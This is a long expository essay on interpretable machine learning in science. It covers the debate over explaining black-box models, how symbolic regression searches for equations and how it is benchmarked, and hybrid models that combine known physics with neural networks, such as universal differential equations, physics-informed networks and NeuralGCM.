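Rudin argues that a perfect explanation of a black box could replace it, while an imperfect one misdescribes it in some cases and so deserves no trust. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, rejects the conclusion about imperfect explanations, because scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas, assumes that the particles never interact. Real particles do, but at low pressure this makes hardly any difference, and the law still gives physicists a genuine understanding of gases.

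Fleisher thinks that LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a black box's behaviour near one case, can work in the same way. Fleisher judges the simple model by whether it picks out the inputs that made the difference to the decision. Critics say LIME offers rationalisations instead of explanations, because its model calculates differently from the black box and sometimes gives different predictions. But if those two features ruled out understanding, much of science would not provide understanding either.

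This answers the dilemma as an argument of principle. An explanation can be false in places and still inform people, so Rudin can't reject all explanations merely for being imperfect. But some idealisations are bad, so a particular explanation may still fail to inform anyone. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed the simplification.

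Sullivan tests explanations against one influential account of idealisation, which allows a model to distort only what makes no difference to the result. The gas law passes because physicists can write out what it omits:

PV/(nRT) = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

The terms after the 1 correct for interactions between particles. As the gas gets thinner, n/V falls and the corrections shrink towards zero. Physicists therefore know when they can safely use the ideal law and that they need a different one at high pressure. The Dutch model fails because who is responsible for the nitrogen depends heavily on how far it travels from a road.

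A local explanation of a black box needs the same sort of limit. Suppose the black box computes x², and an explanation fitted at x = 1 gives the straight line 2x − 1. The error is (x − 1)². At x = 1.1 the explanation gives 1.2 and the black box gives 1.21, which is close enough for most purposes. At x = 3 the explanation gives 5 and the black box gives 9. Anyone who has the error formula knows how far to trust the line. A network with thousands of inputs usually has no such formula, so a reader of the explanation can't tell how far from the fitted point it stays accurate.

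Sullivan mentions a comparison in which the best feature-importance method agreed with the black box almost 85% of the time, but a patient can't tell from that average whether their own case is in the other 15%. Sullivan accepts that explanations may idealise, but still concludes that the leading methods, including counterfactual explanations, often fail this standard. Counterfactual explanations identify the smallest change in the inputs that would have reversed a decision.

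Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes the most direct case for using post-hoc explanations in science. Under what Oh calls "bounded factivity", an explanation may simplify as long as its user acknowledges its limits and tests what it suggests. Oh's example is a study by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on stained images of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. They then used explanation methods to see which structures mattered to the networks' predictions. Research on this disease usually centres on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on two other cell types and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the distance from fat cells to the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, and found that it was shorter in patients with diabetes, after adjusting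 for age, sex and body mass index.

The explanation didn't have to be faithful, because it only gave the researchers an idea. The evidence for the claim about diabetes is the measured distances, which show an association but not yet that the fat cells do any harm. If the explanation had been wrong, the researchers would have wasted some time at the microscope. A patient or a prisoner given a wrong explanation usually has no follow-up measurement to correct it. The idealisation argument is therefore much stronger for generating hypotheses than for justifying a decision about one person.

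Oh also argues that a readable model itself simplifies the world, so people who accept its imperfections should accept those of an explanation too. But a readable model has only one kind of error, its mismatch with the world, and anyone can measure that by comparing predictions with outcomes. An explained black box has a second, the mismatch between the explanation and the model. This second error is in one respect easier to study, because researchers can query a black box as often as they like. They could estimate how often the explanation and the black box agree near a particular case, although the two can give the same answer for different reasons. Oh admits that nobody has yet found a way to measure bounded factivity or said how tight the bounds must be.

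### What a readable model costs

Even if a readable model could match the black box, building it takes time, expertise and money. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) argue in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the usual debate leaves these out. They claim that for some real tasks, developers with a fixed amount of time can improve accuracy only by giving up some explainability, and vice versa. With more time, developers may be able to improve both.

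They propose that developers add up the costs of a decision system over its whole life, including the period before a better model is ready. Suppose a black box is ready after 3 months and saves 10 lives a month. A readable model takes 15 months but saves 11 lives a month, because building it led the team to correct the data. The total saved by the readable model catches up only after 135 months, more than 11 years. (A hospital could use the black box in the meantime and then switch, if anyone still wanted to pay for the second model.)

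Rudin agrees that readable models take more work and thinks that serious decisions justify it. Crook and colleagues accept this too, but they think that if one team spends a year refining the variables for a readable model, a fair comparison would give another team a year to refine and explain a black box, for example by studying the network's internal parts. In the FICO results, the thresholds chosen for the readable model also helped its competitors, so a comparison that gave them to only one side would have been misleading.

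Crook and colleagues also doubt that effort is always enough to make a simple model accurate. For decades, engineers specified by hand the features a computer would use to recognise an object or follow a sentence. Networks that learned their own features then did far better. Nearly everyone can recognise a face, but nobody has reduced that ability to a short list of measurements. Crook and colleagues infer that some fields contain patterns too complex for a simple model to use. But their evidence comes from images, language and games, where Rudin already grants that deep networks lead. It has little bearing on predicting credit scores or re-arrest, where the columns of the data already have a meaning.

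Medicine has both kinds of data, so Grote's judgement is mixed. Grote thinks a regression or a decision tree is unlikely to match a deep network where the network performs exceptionally well, as with some medical images. The realistic alternative is a network with some interpretable parts. One such system for mammograms compares each new image with typical examples it has learned. Its AUC was about 0.84, against 0.91 for radiologists, and it was unclear how an unrestricted network would have done on the same task. Grote still considers interpretable design the most promising approach for medicine, and prefers a model that people understand reasonably well and that performs consistently to one that performs extremely well in some conditions and fails badly in others. Grote acknowledges that this is partly a value judgement.

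### The facts in dispute

Much of the remaining disagreement is about things researchers could measure, such as how much more accurate black boxes are than interpretable models built with the same data, time and skill. London's argument about lost lives has little force if that gap is usually close to zero, because nobody has to give up accuracy for readability. But if the gap is large for some kinds of data, Rudin's proposed ban would lead to deaths in those cases.

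The two camps also make different assumptions about the people who use these models. Rudin expects a doctor or judge with a readable model to notice its mistakes, while the research Grote cites suggests they often won't. Hatherley and colleagues expect doctors to ignore advice they can't understand, but a post-hoc explanation might reassure them as well as a readable model would, perhaps even when the explanation is wrong. As of 2023, Grote knew of no study that had tested whether explanations help medical professionals in realistic clinical conditions.

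It is also unclear how well a good test result carries over to new places, and whether readable models hold up better than black boxes when conditions change. We don't know how large an explanation's error can be in a given case. An explanation method with a trustworthy limit on that error would meet Sullivan's main objection and considerably weaken Rudin's case, since people could then tell when to ignore the explanation.

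In a direct test, two teams would get the same records and budget. One would build an interpretable model and the other a black box with explanations. Researchers would then randomly assign each hospital one of the two models and count how many patients recovered and how many of each model's mistakes the doctors caught.

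## The case for equations: how symbolic regression works and what it has found

A hospital mainly needs a model that is right about its patients, but scientists usually also want to combine a model with other laws, work out what follows, and apply it where nobody has taken measurements. A short formula allows all of this, so some researchers think scientists should want models written as equations, the language of their field. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, argue that people can inspect an equation, manipulate it and relate it to conservation laws and units, which turns observations into a testable hypothesis.

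Kepler's third law, for example, is P = a^1.5, where P is a planet's period in years and a is its distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's distance. A planet on a circular orbit accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²a/P². Since P² = a³, this equals 4π²/a², so the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. A physicist can therefore use simple algebra to get from a pattern in astronomers' tables to a claim about gravity, but could not do the same with a neural network that predicted the same periods. The formula would also be easy to refute if it were wrong, because it has the same exponent for every planet and a single well-measured exception would disprove it.

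### From BACON to evolving formulas

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the automated search for equations to BACON, a program by Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon. BACON looked for combinations of measurements that stay constant. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried their product. The table applies these rules to the six planets Kepler knew.

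| Planet | a | P | a/P | a²/P | a³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.324 | 3.088 | 1.000 |

A planet's distance a and period P rise together, so BACON takes their ratio, a/P. This ratio falls as a rises, so BACON multiplies it by a to get a²/P. Since a²/P rises as a/P falls, BACON multiplies them to get a³/P², which is 1 for every planet to within about 0.2%. King thinks BACON mattered less for the laws it rediscovered than for showing that a machine could carry out part of scientific discovery in explicit steps.

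Rules like these work best on laws made of products and ratios. John Koza's genetic programming assumed less about the answer. *Interpretable Neural PDE Solvers using Symbolic Frameworks* (2023) credits it as the origin of symbolic regression. Koza treated formulas as an evolving population in which the more accurate ones leave more descendants.

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used this kind of search on motion-tracking data from real pendulums, including a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic. Their program found formulas for conserved quantities such as energy. A search for constant quantities can also return trivial formulas such as x − x, which is constant whatever the pendulum does. To rule these out, Schmidt and Lipson scored each formula on whether its derivatives matched the way the measured quantities changed relative to one another.

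### Searching through expression trees

A computer can store a formula as a tree. For a^1.5, the top node is the power operation, and the two nodes below it are the variable a and the constant 1.5. Researchers often measure a formula's complexity by counting nodes, so this one has a complexity of 3. (Node count is only a rough guide to how hard a formula is to read, which a later section takes up.)

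Trying every tree soon becomes impossible as the trees get larger. With one variable, one constant and the four operations of arithmetic, there are 16 trees with three nodes, about 2.8 million with 11 and about 36 trillion with 21. Many of these are the same formula written differently, but the number of distinct formulas also grows too quickly to check them all.

Genetic programming samples this space instead. It starts with small random formulas and scores them on the data. Mutation changes one part of a good formula, for example by replacing the a in a^1.5 with a + 2. Crossover swaps branches between two formulas, so a^1.5 and 3 × sin(a) might produce a^sin(a) and 3 × 1.5. Most offspring are useless, but the program keeps the occasional improvement and builds on it. PySR, Miles Cranmer's widely used program, evolves several populations at once, simplifying formulas and adjusting their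 constants along the way.

*When Good Equations Get Bad Scores* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes symbolic regression as two loops. The outer loop proposes a structure, such as sin(ax + b), leaving the constants a and b unset. The inner loop looks for the constants that minimise the mean squared error on the data, and returns the lowest error it finds as that structure's score. So sin(2x) and sin(3.3x + π) count as one structure, and the outer loop doesn't have to find 3.3 by chance.

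A search that rewarded only low error would produce longer and longer formulas, because extra terms can always fit a little more of the noise. PySR therefore keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each size. It discards any that are no more accurate than a shorter one, and the rest form the Pareto front. The user then looks for a point on the front where the error has just dropped sharply and longer formulas reduce it only slightly.

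### Three formulas for the planets

Suppose a search on the six planets in the table returns three candidates: a straight line, a power law, and a polynomial with terms up to a⁵. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in years. The last column is for Uranus, which nobody identified as a planet until 1781, more than 150 years after Kepler published the law. Its actual period is 84.0 years.

| Formula | Nodes | Error on six planets | Predicted period of Uranus |
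|---|---|---|---|
| P = 2.844a | 3 | 2.09 | 54.6 years |
| P = a^1.5 | 3 | 0.003 | 84.1 years |
| Polynomial with six fitted constants | 21 | 0 | −595 years |

The power law is clearly better than the line because it has the same number of nodes and an error several hundred times smaller. If the exponent is left as a free constant for the inner loop to fit, least squares gives 1.5000.

The polynomial is harder to dismiss because it fits the data perfectly and so also lies on the Pareto front. But that fit is no evidence for it, because a polynomial with six constants can pass through any six points with different distances, even if Kepler had invented the periods. The power law matches the periods of the six planets to within about two days with only one constant. The polynomial is also extremely sensitive to small errors. Adding 0.001 years (less than nine hours) to the period of Venus would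 raise the predicted period of Uranus by 277 years.

A flexible curve can predict well between the points it was fitted to, but it usually goes wrong beyond them unless it has the right form. *Complex Equation Learner* (Garmaev, Gauché and Fink, 2026) therefore tests formulas outside the range of the training data as well as inside it. Such a test eliminates many wrong formulas, but passing it doesn't prove that a formula is right, because several can pass, as a later section explains.

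### Making the search smaller

Sparse regression avoids tree search altogether. Its best-known version, SINDy, which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016, finds equations for how a system changes over time. The name stands for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. The user supplies a library of possible terms, and SINDy solves

dX/dt = Θ(X) Ξ.

Here X holds the measurements at each moment, dX/dt is their rate of change, Θ(X) has a column for each term in the library, and Ξ holds the coefficients. The method assumes that most coefficients are zero.

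As a made-up example, let x be the number of hares and y the number of foxes, both in thousands, and let the library contain 1, x, y, x², xy and y². Ordinary least squares might give

dx/dt = 0.01 + 0.48x − 0.02y + 0.03x² − 0.79xy + 0.01y².

SINDy sets every coefficient smaller in magnitude than a chosen threshold, say 0.1, to zero. It then refits the remaining terms and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The result might be dx/dt = 0.50x − 0.80xy, which an ecologist can read directly as hares (x) multiplying at a steady rate and foxes (y) eating them in proportion to how often the two meet.

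Each step is an ordinary linear regression, so SINDy is fast. But its answer can contain only terms from the library. Garmaev and colleagues note that it does badly when the library lacks an essential term and gets harder to use as the library grows. SINDy also needs rates of change, and estimating them magnifies noise. If position readings taken every 0.1 seconds may each be off by 0.01 metres, a speed calculated from two successive readings may be off by 0.2 metres per second.

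AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark released in 2020, uses physics to narrow the search for an equation, partly by checking units. Suppose the period of a pendulum might depend on its length in metres, its mass in kilograms and gravity in metres per second squared. Only √(length/gravity) has units of seconds, so mass can be ruled out. For small swings, the program then only has to find the constant factor, 2π, from the data.

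Symmetry can also simplify the search. The force between two stars depends on their six coordinates, three for each star, only through the three differences between them. AI Feynman detects this by training a neural network to imitate the data, then checking whether the network's output changes when both stars are shifted by the same amount. If it doesn't, the search can use the three differences in place of the six coordinates. The network only guides the search, so nobody has to be able to read it. The program recovered all 100 equations in a test set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, compared with 71 for earlier public software.

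### Language models that propose formulas

Genetic programming doesn't use knowledge of the system being studied. LLM-SR gives a language model a description of the problem and asks it to write formulas as short programs with the constants left blank. An ordinary optimiser fits the constants, and the best results go into the next prompt. The search can then use a chemist's habits, such as trying an exponential for a decay, without anyone writing them down as rules.

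Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, combine this with the idea behind SINDy. A language model proposes about five new terms at a time, which need not come from a preset library, and least squares gives each a weight. The program then sets each weight to zero in turn and records how much the error rises on separate validation data. It keeps the six terms whose removal raises the error most and reports the dropped terms to the language model.

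Newer systems work as agents that choose their own next step. SR-Scientist, for example, can write code to analyse the data before it suggests a formula. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports that removing this tool cut the share of problems SR-Scientist fitted to within 1% from 63.6% to 35.7% with one language model, and by less with two others. With the first model, at least, the system was relying substantially on the data and not just on memorised formulas.

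Li and colleagues optimise the agent's instructions. Their system, HarnessSR, gives a language model roles such as planning a search or diagnosing why a formula fails, and can set which variables, operations and starting formulas PySR uses. They tested it on LSR-Synth, 129 invented problems in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. A problem counts as solved if at least 95% of test predictions are within 1% of the true value. With the language model Qwen3.6-35B, HarnessSR solved 65.4%, against 46.5% for SR-Scientist and 32.8% for PySR on its own. Before its instructions were tuned, HarnessSR solved only 5.4%, so a language model with poor instructions can do much worse than PySR alone. PySR took about 13 seconds per problem, compared with nearly four minutes for HarnessSR and over an hour for SR-Scientist.

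### What the searches have found

In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a graph neural network on 30 years of real trajectories of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. Each body was a node in the network, and a single shared function computed the force between any two of them. The researchers then used symbolic regression to find a formula that reproduced this function, and the formula matched Newton's law of gravitation. The network was not given the masses and learned them along with the force.

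The network's structure made the formula much easier to find. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) explains, for a similar method, that the search only has to describe how one pair interacts, however many neighbours each body has. One formula therefore covers all 45 pairs among ten bodies. The network did start with a lot of physics, since its builders assumed Newton's second and third laws of motion and that the force doesn't depend on where the system is or which way it faces. With those assumptions, the data were enough to determine how gravity varies with mass and distance.

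In 2024, Arthur Grundner and colleagues derived a new equation for cloud cover. Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes too large to show individual clouds, so they need a formula for how much of each box is cloudy. The team derived theirs from a much finer simulation that resolves storms. The equation has 11 adjustable parameters and accounts for 94% of the variation in cloud cover (R² = 0.94), about as much as neural networks did. The team then adjusted the equation and the other schemes they had selected, including the networks, to a dataset based on real weather observations, and the equation transferred best. Supporters of equations expect this advantage in extrapolation. But because the equation came from a simulation, any errors in how the simulation represents clouds could have carried over to it.

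The clearest results from laboratory measurements concern constitutive laws, the formulas engineers need to describe how a material responds to force. *Beyond empirical models* (Xu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) describes a search called GraphED that represents formulas as graphs instead of trees. It looks for one structure that works for many materials and fits the constants separately for each, just as every spring obeys one law but has its own stiffness. The work appeared in *Science Advances* in September 2026 (陈, 2026, *把公式画成“图”，AI自动发现固体材料本构定律*).

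One of its laws describes how much stronger a metal is when deformed quickly. The team collected 408 data points on 40 materials, mostly steel alloys, and allowed at most two constants per material. The new law's mean squared error was 6.9 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻³ for the best existing law, which also has two constants.

Another describes how metal hardens as it deforms. The search produced two formulas with almost the same error but very different structures, so Xu and colleagues used their knowledge of how metals behave to choose between them. They picked the slightly less accurate one because it is smoother and never divides by zero in the range that matters. A combined law for hardening and deformation speed had a mean squared error of 646 on ten materials, against 1,109 for the widely used Johnson–Cook model.

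For lithium, a battery metal whose mechanics are less well understood, the new formulas fitted measurements at different temperatures with a relative error of 1.86% and at different speeds with 0.533%. They increase linearly with stress, whereas the conventional model uses a power law. The fits are impressive, but the search used the same data, so new experiments would be a harder test. *Engineering-Oriented Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports another new material law, found by a language-model agent. The law extends the classic Mooney–Rivlin formula for rubber with a term for stiffening at the limit of stretch.

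When Saveliev and colleagues ran their search on genomic data, it found a term linking DNA methylation, a chemical mark on genes, to places where the enzyme that copies genes pauses. They then tested the link in a new experiment by treating cells and sequencing them, and the results supported it. The readable term helped because biologists could see which relationship to test.

Apart from the law of gravity, which was already known, these formulas are working descriptions of particular materials and processes. They are useful to engineers and climate modellers but much narrower in scope than Newton's laws.

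### How often the searches succeed

Nobody knows the true formula behind real data, so researchers measure success on problems whose formula is known. SRBench, which began in 2021, was the first large comparison of this kind. It was meant to replace what Cava Lab's *SRBench* describes as small problems, toy datasets and weak comparisons.

Later results show that a method can predict well yet rarely find the right formula. On the easy part of SRSD, a test based on Feynman's equations, *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) reports that a method called SBP-GP predicted accurately on 87.3% of problems but recovered only 8.0% of the formulas. Adding irrelevant inputs cut PySR's recovery rate on the easy problems from 60% to 20%. MOSAIC-SR itself still recovered 74% of the easy formulas but only about 31% of the hard ones. Real datasets nearly always contain irrelevant columns, so the lower figures are probably a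 better guide to how these methods perform in practice.

Some methods do very well under favourable conditions. *MorphingNet* (2026) describes a network whose units are mathematical operations, so the trained network is itself a formula. A clean-up step then shortens the formula, in one case from 92 operations and 1,478 constants to 6 operations and 9 constants. The method returned the exact generating formula in 96 of the 104 cases where its library contained the necessary functions.

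The main test for language models is LLM-SRBench, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its two parts are LSR-Synth, described above, and LSR-Transform, which rewrites known physics formulas in unfamiliar forms. The best system at the time recovered 31.5% of the benchmark's formulas. In October 2026, a team at Tsinghua University released SRHarness, a different system from HarnessSR. It stores every candidate formula with the evidence for it, so that an agent can compare them, return to an old idea or start again. *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives these recovery rates on LSR-Transform. Codex is OpenAI's general coding agent.

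| System | Scientific context given | Names and context removed |
|---|---|---|
| SRHarness with DeepSeek-v4-flash | 93.69% | 72.97% |
| SR-Scientist | 62.16% | 39.64% |
| Codex with DeepSeek-v4-flash | – | 20.72% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | – | 68.47% |

SRHarness needs only a cheap language model. With the slightly newer DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, it made accurate predictions on 95.5% of the LSR-Synth problems within the range of the training data and 92.4% outside it. Computers can now find most of the formulas in this benchmark. Explaining the mechanism behind a formula is harder, and a later section discusses MechBench, a test of that ability. Finding equations for three-dimensional surfaces is further from solved. In *SURFACEBENCH*, Kabra et al. (2026) found that no method did well across all the ways of writing these equations.

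### Memorised laws and badly fitted constants

Language models are trained on textbooks, so if the inputs are called "distance from the Sun" and "orbital period", a model can write down Kepler's law without using the data. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) warns that high scores on SRBench and SRSD may partly reflect this kind of recall. LSR-Transform makes recall harder by rearranging the formulas. For example, if the textbook formula gives the force, the task might be to find a distance as a function of force and mass. But a language model that can recall the original formula can often rearrange it too.

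The right-hand column of the table shows that, without names and context, SRHarness lost about 21 percentage points and SR-Scientist about 23. Not all of that loss reflects memorisation, because names and context also indicate what the variables mean, which a real scientist would know and use. But for a phenomenon that no textbook covers, the score without names and context seems the fairer forecast. Even that score may be too high, because the hidden answers are rearranged textbook laws whose forms a language model may recognise.

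Badly fitted constants, by contrast, make a search look worse than it could be. Suppose the true law is y = sin(5x), with data for x from 0 to 10, and the outer loop correctly proposes sin(bx). If the inner loop starts at b = 4, the two waves soon drift out of phase, and small changes in b don't realign them. The optimiser settles near b = 4.2 with a mean squared error of about 0.9. The formula y = 0 would score about 0.5, so the search rejects the right structure in favour of a worthless one. Only a starting value between roughly 4.55 and 5.45 leads to the correct answer. Division causes similar difficulties. Garmaev and colleagues show that when a program fits 1/(x + a) to data from 1/x, different data points push a in opposite directions, and these pushes largely cancel out.

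Across several benchmarks, Wang and colleagues refitted formulas that symbolic regression searches had discarded. After refitting, nearly a quarter were better than the formulas kept in their place, and in the worst cases nearly two thirds were.

Their remedy, SAGE-Fit, separates the constants by type. In a × sin(bx + c), the best a follows from a simple linear calculation once b and c are fixed, so the program searches for two numbers instead of three. SAGE-Fit then chooses starting points that produce different curves, since different numbers can give the same curve, as with sin(x) and sin(x + 2π). Wang and colleagues added SAGE-Fit to PySR, LLM-SR and two other systems without changing how any of them proposed formulas, and all four became more accurate and recovered more of the true equations.

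## The case for combining known physics with learned parts

Searching for a whole equation makes sense when nobody knows it, but often people already know most of it. A chemical engineer knows that the sugar going into a fermentation tank must stay there, flow out or feed the microbes, but may not know how fast the microbes grow. Supporters of hybrid models, also called grey-box models, would keep the equations from theory and train a network to fill in only the missing piece. The rest of the model stays readable, and the opaque part represents a known quantity, in this case the growth rate.

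Proponents also expect a hybrid model to need less data. Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, point out that in many fields experiments cost too much to supply the large datasets that deep learning needs. Scientists in those fields still rely on mechanistic models, which describe in equations how a system works. A hybrid with conservation of mass built in doesn't have to learn it, so all the data can go towards learning an unknown growth rate.

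### Where the network goes

In 1992 Dimitris Psichogios and Lyle Ungar built an early hybrid for a fermentation tank to which an operator keeps adding sugar solution. If X is the concentration of microbes, F the rate of inflow and V the volume of liquid, then

dX/dt = μX − (F/V)X.

The last term is dilution and needs no data. The growth rate μ depends on conditions in the tank in a way that is hard to write as an equation, so a network estimates it from those conditions. With 10 grams of microbes per litre, a growth rate of 0.2 per hour and an F/V of 0.05 per hour, the concentration rises by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 grams per litre each hour. A biologist can't see why the network produced 0.2, but can judge whether it is a believable growth rate. Psichogios and Ungar found that the hybrid needed far fewer examples than a pure network and extrapolated better.

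A residual hybrid instead adds a learned correction to the finished prediction of a mechanistic model m:

y = m(x) + NN(x).

The network NN trains on the errors of the physics model m. We can't see why the network makes a given correction, but we can see how large the correction is. If m predicts 70 degrees and the network adds 1, the physics accounts for most of the prediction, but if the network adds 30, the physics explains little of the result.

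In a universal differential equation the correction applies to a rate of change:

dx/dt = f(x) + NN(x).

Here f is the known part. During training, a solver steps the equation forward in time, and an optimiser compares the result with the measurements and adjusts the network's weights. This requires calculating how each of perhaps thousands of weights affects the whole trajectory. Rackauckas and colleagues use adjoint methods, which calculate all these effects by solving one extra equation, often backwards in time, instead of doing one extra run per weight. Anyone can read f, and if the network has only one or two inputs, they can also plot what it learned.

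Physics-informed networks work differently, because the network is the solution and not a term in the equation. It takes a place x and a time t and returns, say, the temperature û(x, t). The builder writes the equation into the loss:

Loss = misfit to the data + λ × average of (violation of the equation)².

For a substance that a steady current carries along at speed β, the violation is ∂û/∂t + β ∂û/∂x, which is zero wherever the network obeys the law. This loss constrains the network's outputs but doesn't make the network readable. People can read the equation, which the builder knew before training, and any constant in it that training estimated, such as β. The computation that produces û is as opaque as in any other network. The network may not obey the equation either, because λ only sets how heavily violations are penalized. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues warn in *Characterizing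 possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (2021) that a simulation which conserves energy only approximately may behave qualitatively differently from the real system.

Some builders make violations impossible instead. Suppose a network models water moving between two tanks. If it predicts both levels, water can appear from nowhere. If it predicts only the flow, and the program subtracts that from one tank and adds it to the other, the total can't change however bad the prediction is. Hamiltonian neural networks, which Sam Greydanus, Misko Dzamba and Jason Yosinski introduced in 2019, do something similar for energy. The network learns a single function H of position q and momentum p, and the program derives the motion from it:

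dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

The rate of change of H is then (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0, so H stays constant apart from small errors in the solver. A reader can rely on that guarantee without understanding H, which is still a network. But the guarantee doesn't suit every system. A real pendulum loses energy to friction, which this kind of network can't represent without an added term.

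### A pendulum with unknown friction

As a made-up example, take a pendulum one metre long with angle φ and speed ω in radians per second. Gravity is known and friction isn't, so the builder writes

dω/dt = −9.81 sin φ − N(ω),

where N is a small network. Training starts with random weights, and the first computed swing looks nothing like the filmed one. The optimiser adjusts the weights until the computed angles match the film.

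The builder can now use the network to estimate the friction at any speed. Suppose it returns 0.05, 0.15, 0.51 and 1.04 at speeds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. (Friction in the other direction has the same size and the opposite sign.) The builder then uses symbolic regression, or here just least squares, to look for a formula that fits these values.

| Formula for the friction | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0.303ω | 0.123 |
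| 0.118ω² | 0.029 |
| 0.059ω + 0.096ω² | 0.005 |

The third formula is clearly the best, and it makes physical sense, with one term for a sticky bearing and another for air resistance. The builder can put it into the equation and discard the network. If the true friction is 0.05ω + 0.10ω², the first constant is 18% too high because the network's small errors carried over into the fit. Refitting the two constants to the filmed angles would reduce this error.

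The formula also helps outside the range of the data. If the filmed pendulum never moved faster than about 3 radians per second, nothing in the data constrains what the network returns at 5. The formula gives 2.70 there, and the true value is 2.75.

Rackauckas and colleagues did the same with a simulated population of predators and prey, for which they had frequent counts of the prey but few of the predators. They supplied the birth rate of the prey and assumed that predators die off at a steady rate:

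dx/dt = αx + U₁(x, y), dy/dt = −δy + U₂(x, y).

Neural networks learned U₁ and U₂, the effects of the two species on each other, and sparse regression then recovered the correct formulas from them. SINDy, a sparse regression method, failed when applied directly to the same data because the measurements were too far apart. The trained networks can be evaluated at as many points as the regression needs.

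This procedure works best when the missing piece depends on one or two quantities. In bigger problems the network usually stays in the model.

### A weather model with a learned part

Conventional models of the atmosphere solve the equations of fluid motion on a grid and use hand-made formulas for anything smaller than a grid cell, such as cloud cover. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) introduced NeuralGCM, a Google model that keeps the equations but replaces the formulas with a neural network. At each time step, the network takes in the state of a column of air and returns how much small-scale processes change its temperature, wind and moisture. The solver adds these changes to the ones it computes from the equations. The team trained the network inside the solver, on whole forecasts, so that it learned to correct errors that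 build up over days.

NeuralGCM, which combines known physical equations with a neural network, made forecasts for up to 10 days ahead that were about as good as those of the best purely learned models at the time. Its ensembles, sets of forecasts from slightly different starting points, matched those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for up to 15 days. With observed sea temperatures as an input, it also tracked the global temperature over several decades, which purely learned models had not managed. Still, only 22 of 37 forty-year runs stayed stable. In a test with seas 4 degrees warmer, the model no longer responded as physics-based models do. The known equations hold in a warmer world, but the network was trained only on the recent climate.

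NeuralGCM also shows that a "confined" opaque part can still cover many processes. In the first version, the network returned only the total change in moisture, so the model could give rainfall minus evaporation but not rainfall itself. A meteorologist who asked why a region was drying out could see only the contribution of the winds and that of everything else combined. The cloud-cover equation from the previous section is far easier to read, but it describes only one of the processes this network covers.

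A later version, trained on satellite measurements of rain, does predict rainfall. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers forecasts of the monsoon's arrival that were partly based on NeuralGCM.

### When physics-informed networks fail

Physics-informed networks have a more mixed record. Krishnapriyan and colleagues tested them on problems with simple exact solutions. In one, a sine wave moves at speed β, so the solution is sin(x − βt). They used a network with four layers of 50 units, tried many settings and averaged at least ten runs. A network that returned zero everywhere would have a relative error of 100%.

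| Speed β | Error, ordinary training | Error, staged training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 89.7% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 5.3% |

In staged training, the network first learns a slow wave, and the wave speed β is then increased in steps. The same network does well this way, so it must have been large enough, and Krishnapriyan and colleagues attribute its earlier failure to the optimisation. As β rises, the penalty makes the loss so irregular that the optimiser gets stuck. Reducing the penalty's weight λ smooths the loss but yields solutions that break the equation. On a reaction-diffusion problem, the error was 93% when the network learned the whole time span at once and about 2% when it learned one short interval after another.

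A low penalty for violating the equation is weak evidence that a network's solution is right, because a wrong solution can also satisfy the equation. For example, û = 0 satisfies the wave equation at every point and violates only the starting condition, which is a separate part of the loss.

*FP64 is All You Need* (2025) disputes the diagnosis. It argues that the optimiser isn't trapped but stops too early, because networks are usually trained with about seven digits of precision, too few to detect further progress. It reports that ordinary physics-informed networks solved the standard failure cases when trained with about sixteen digits. If that holds generally, the remedy is easy to apply, though it slows training. Users would still need to check some answers with a conventional solver, since they can't tell from the loss alone whether training has finished.

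The usual reason for not using the conventional solver for everything is speed, but the published evidence for a speed advantage is poor. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluids. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) used a weak version of that method for comparison. They also found signs that researchers often leave negative results unpublished.

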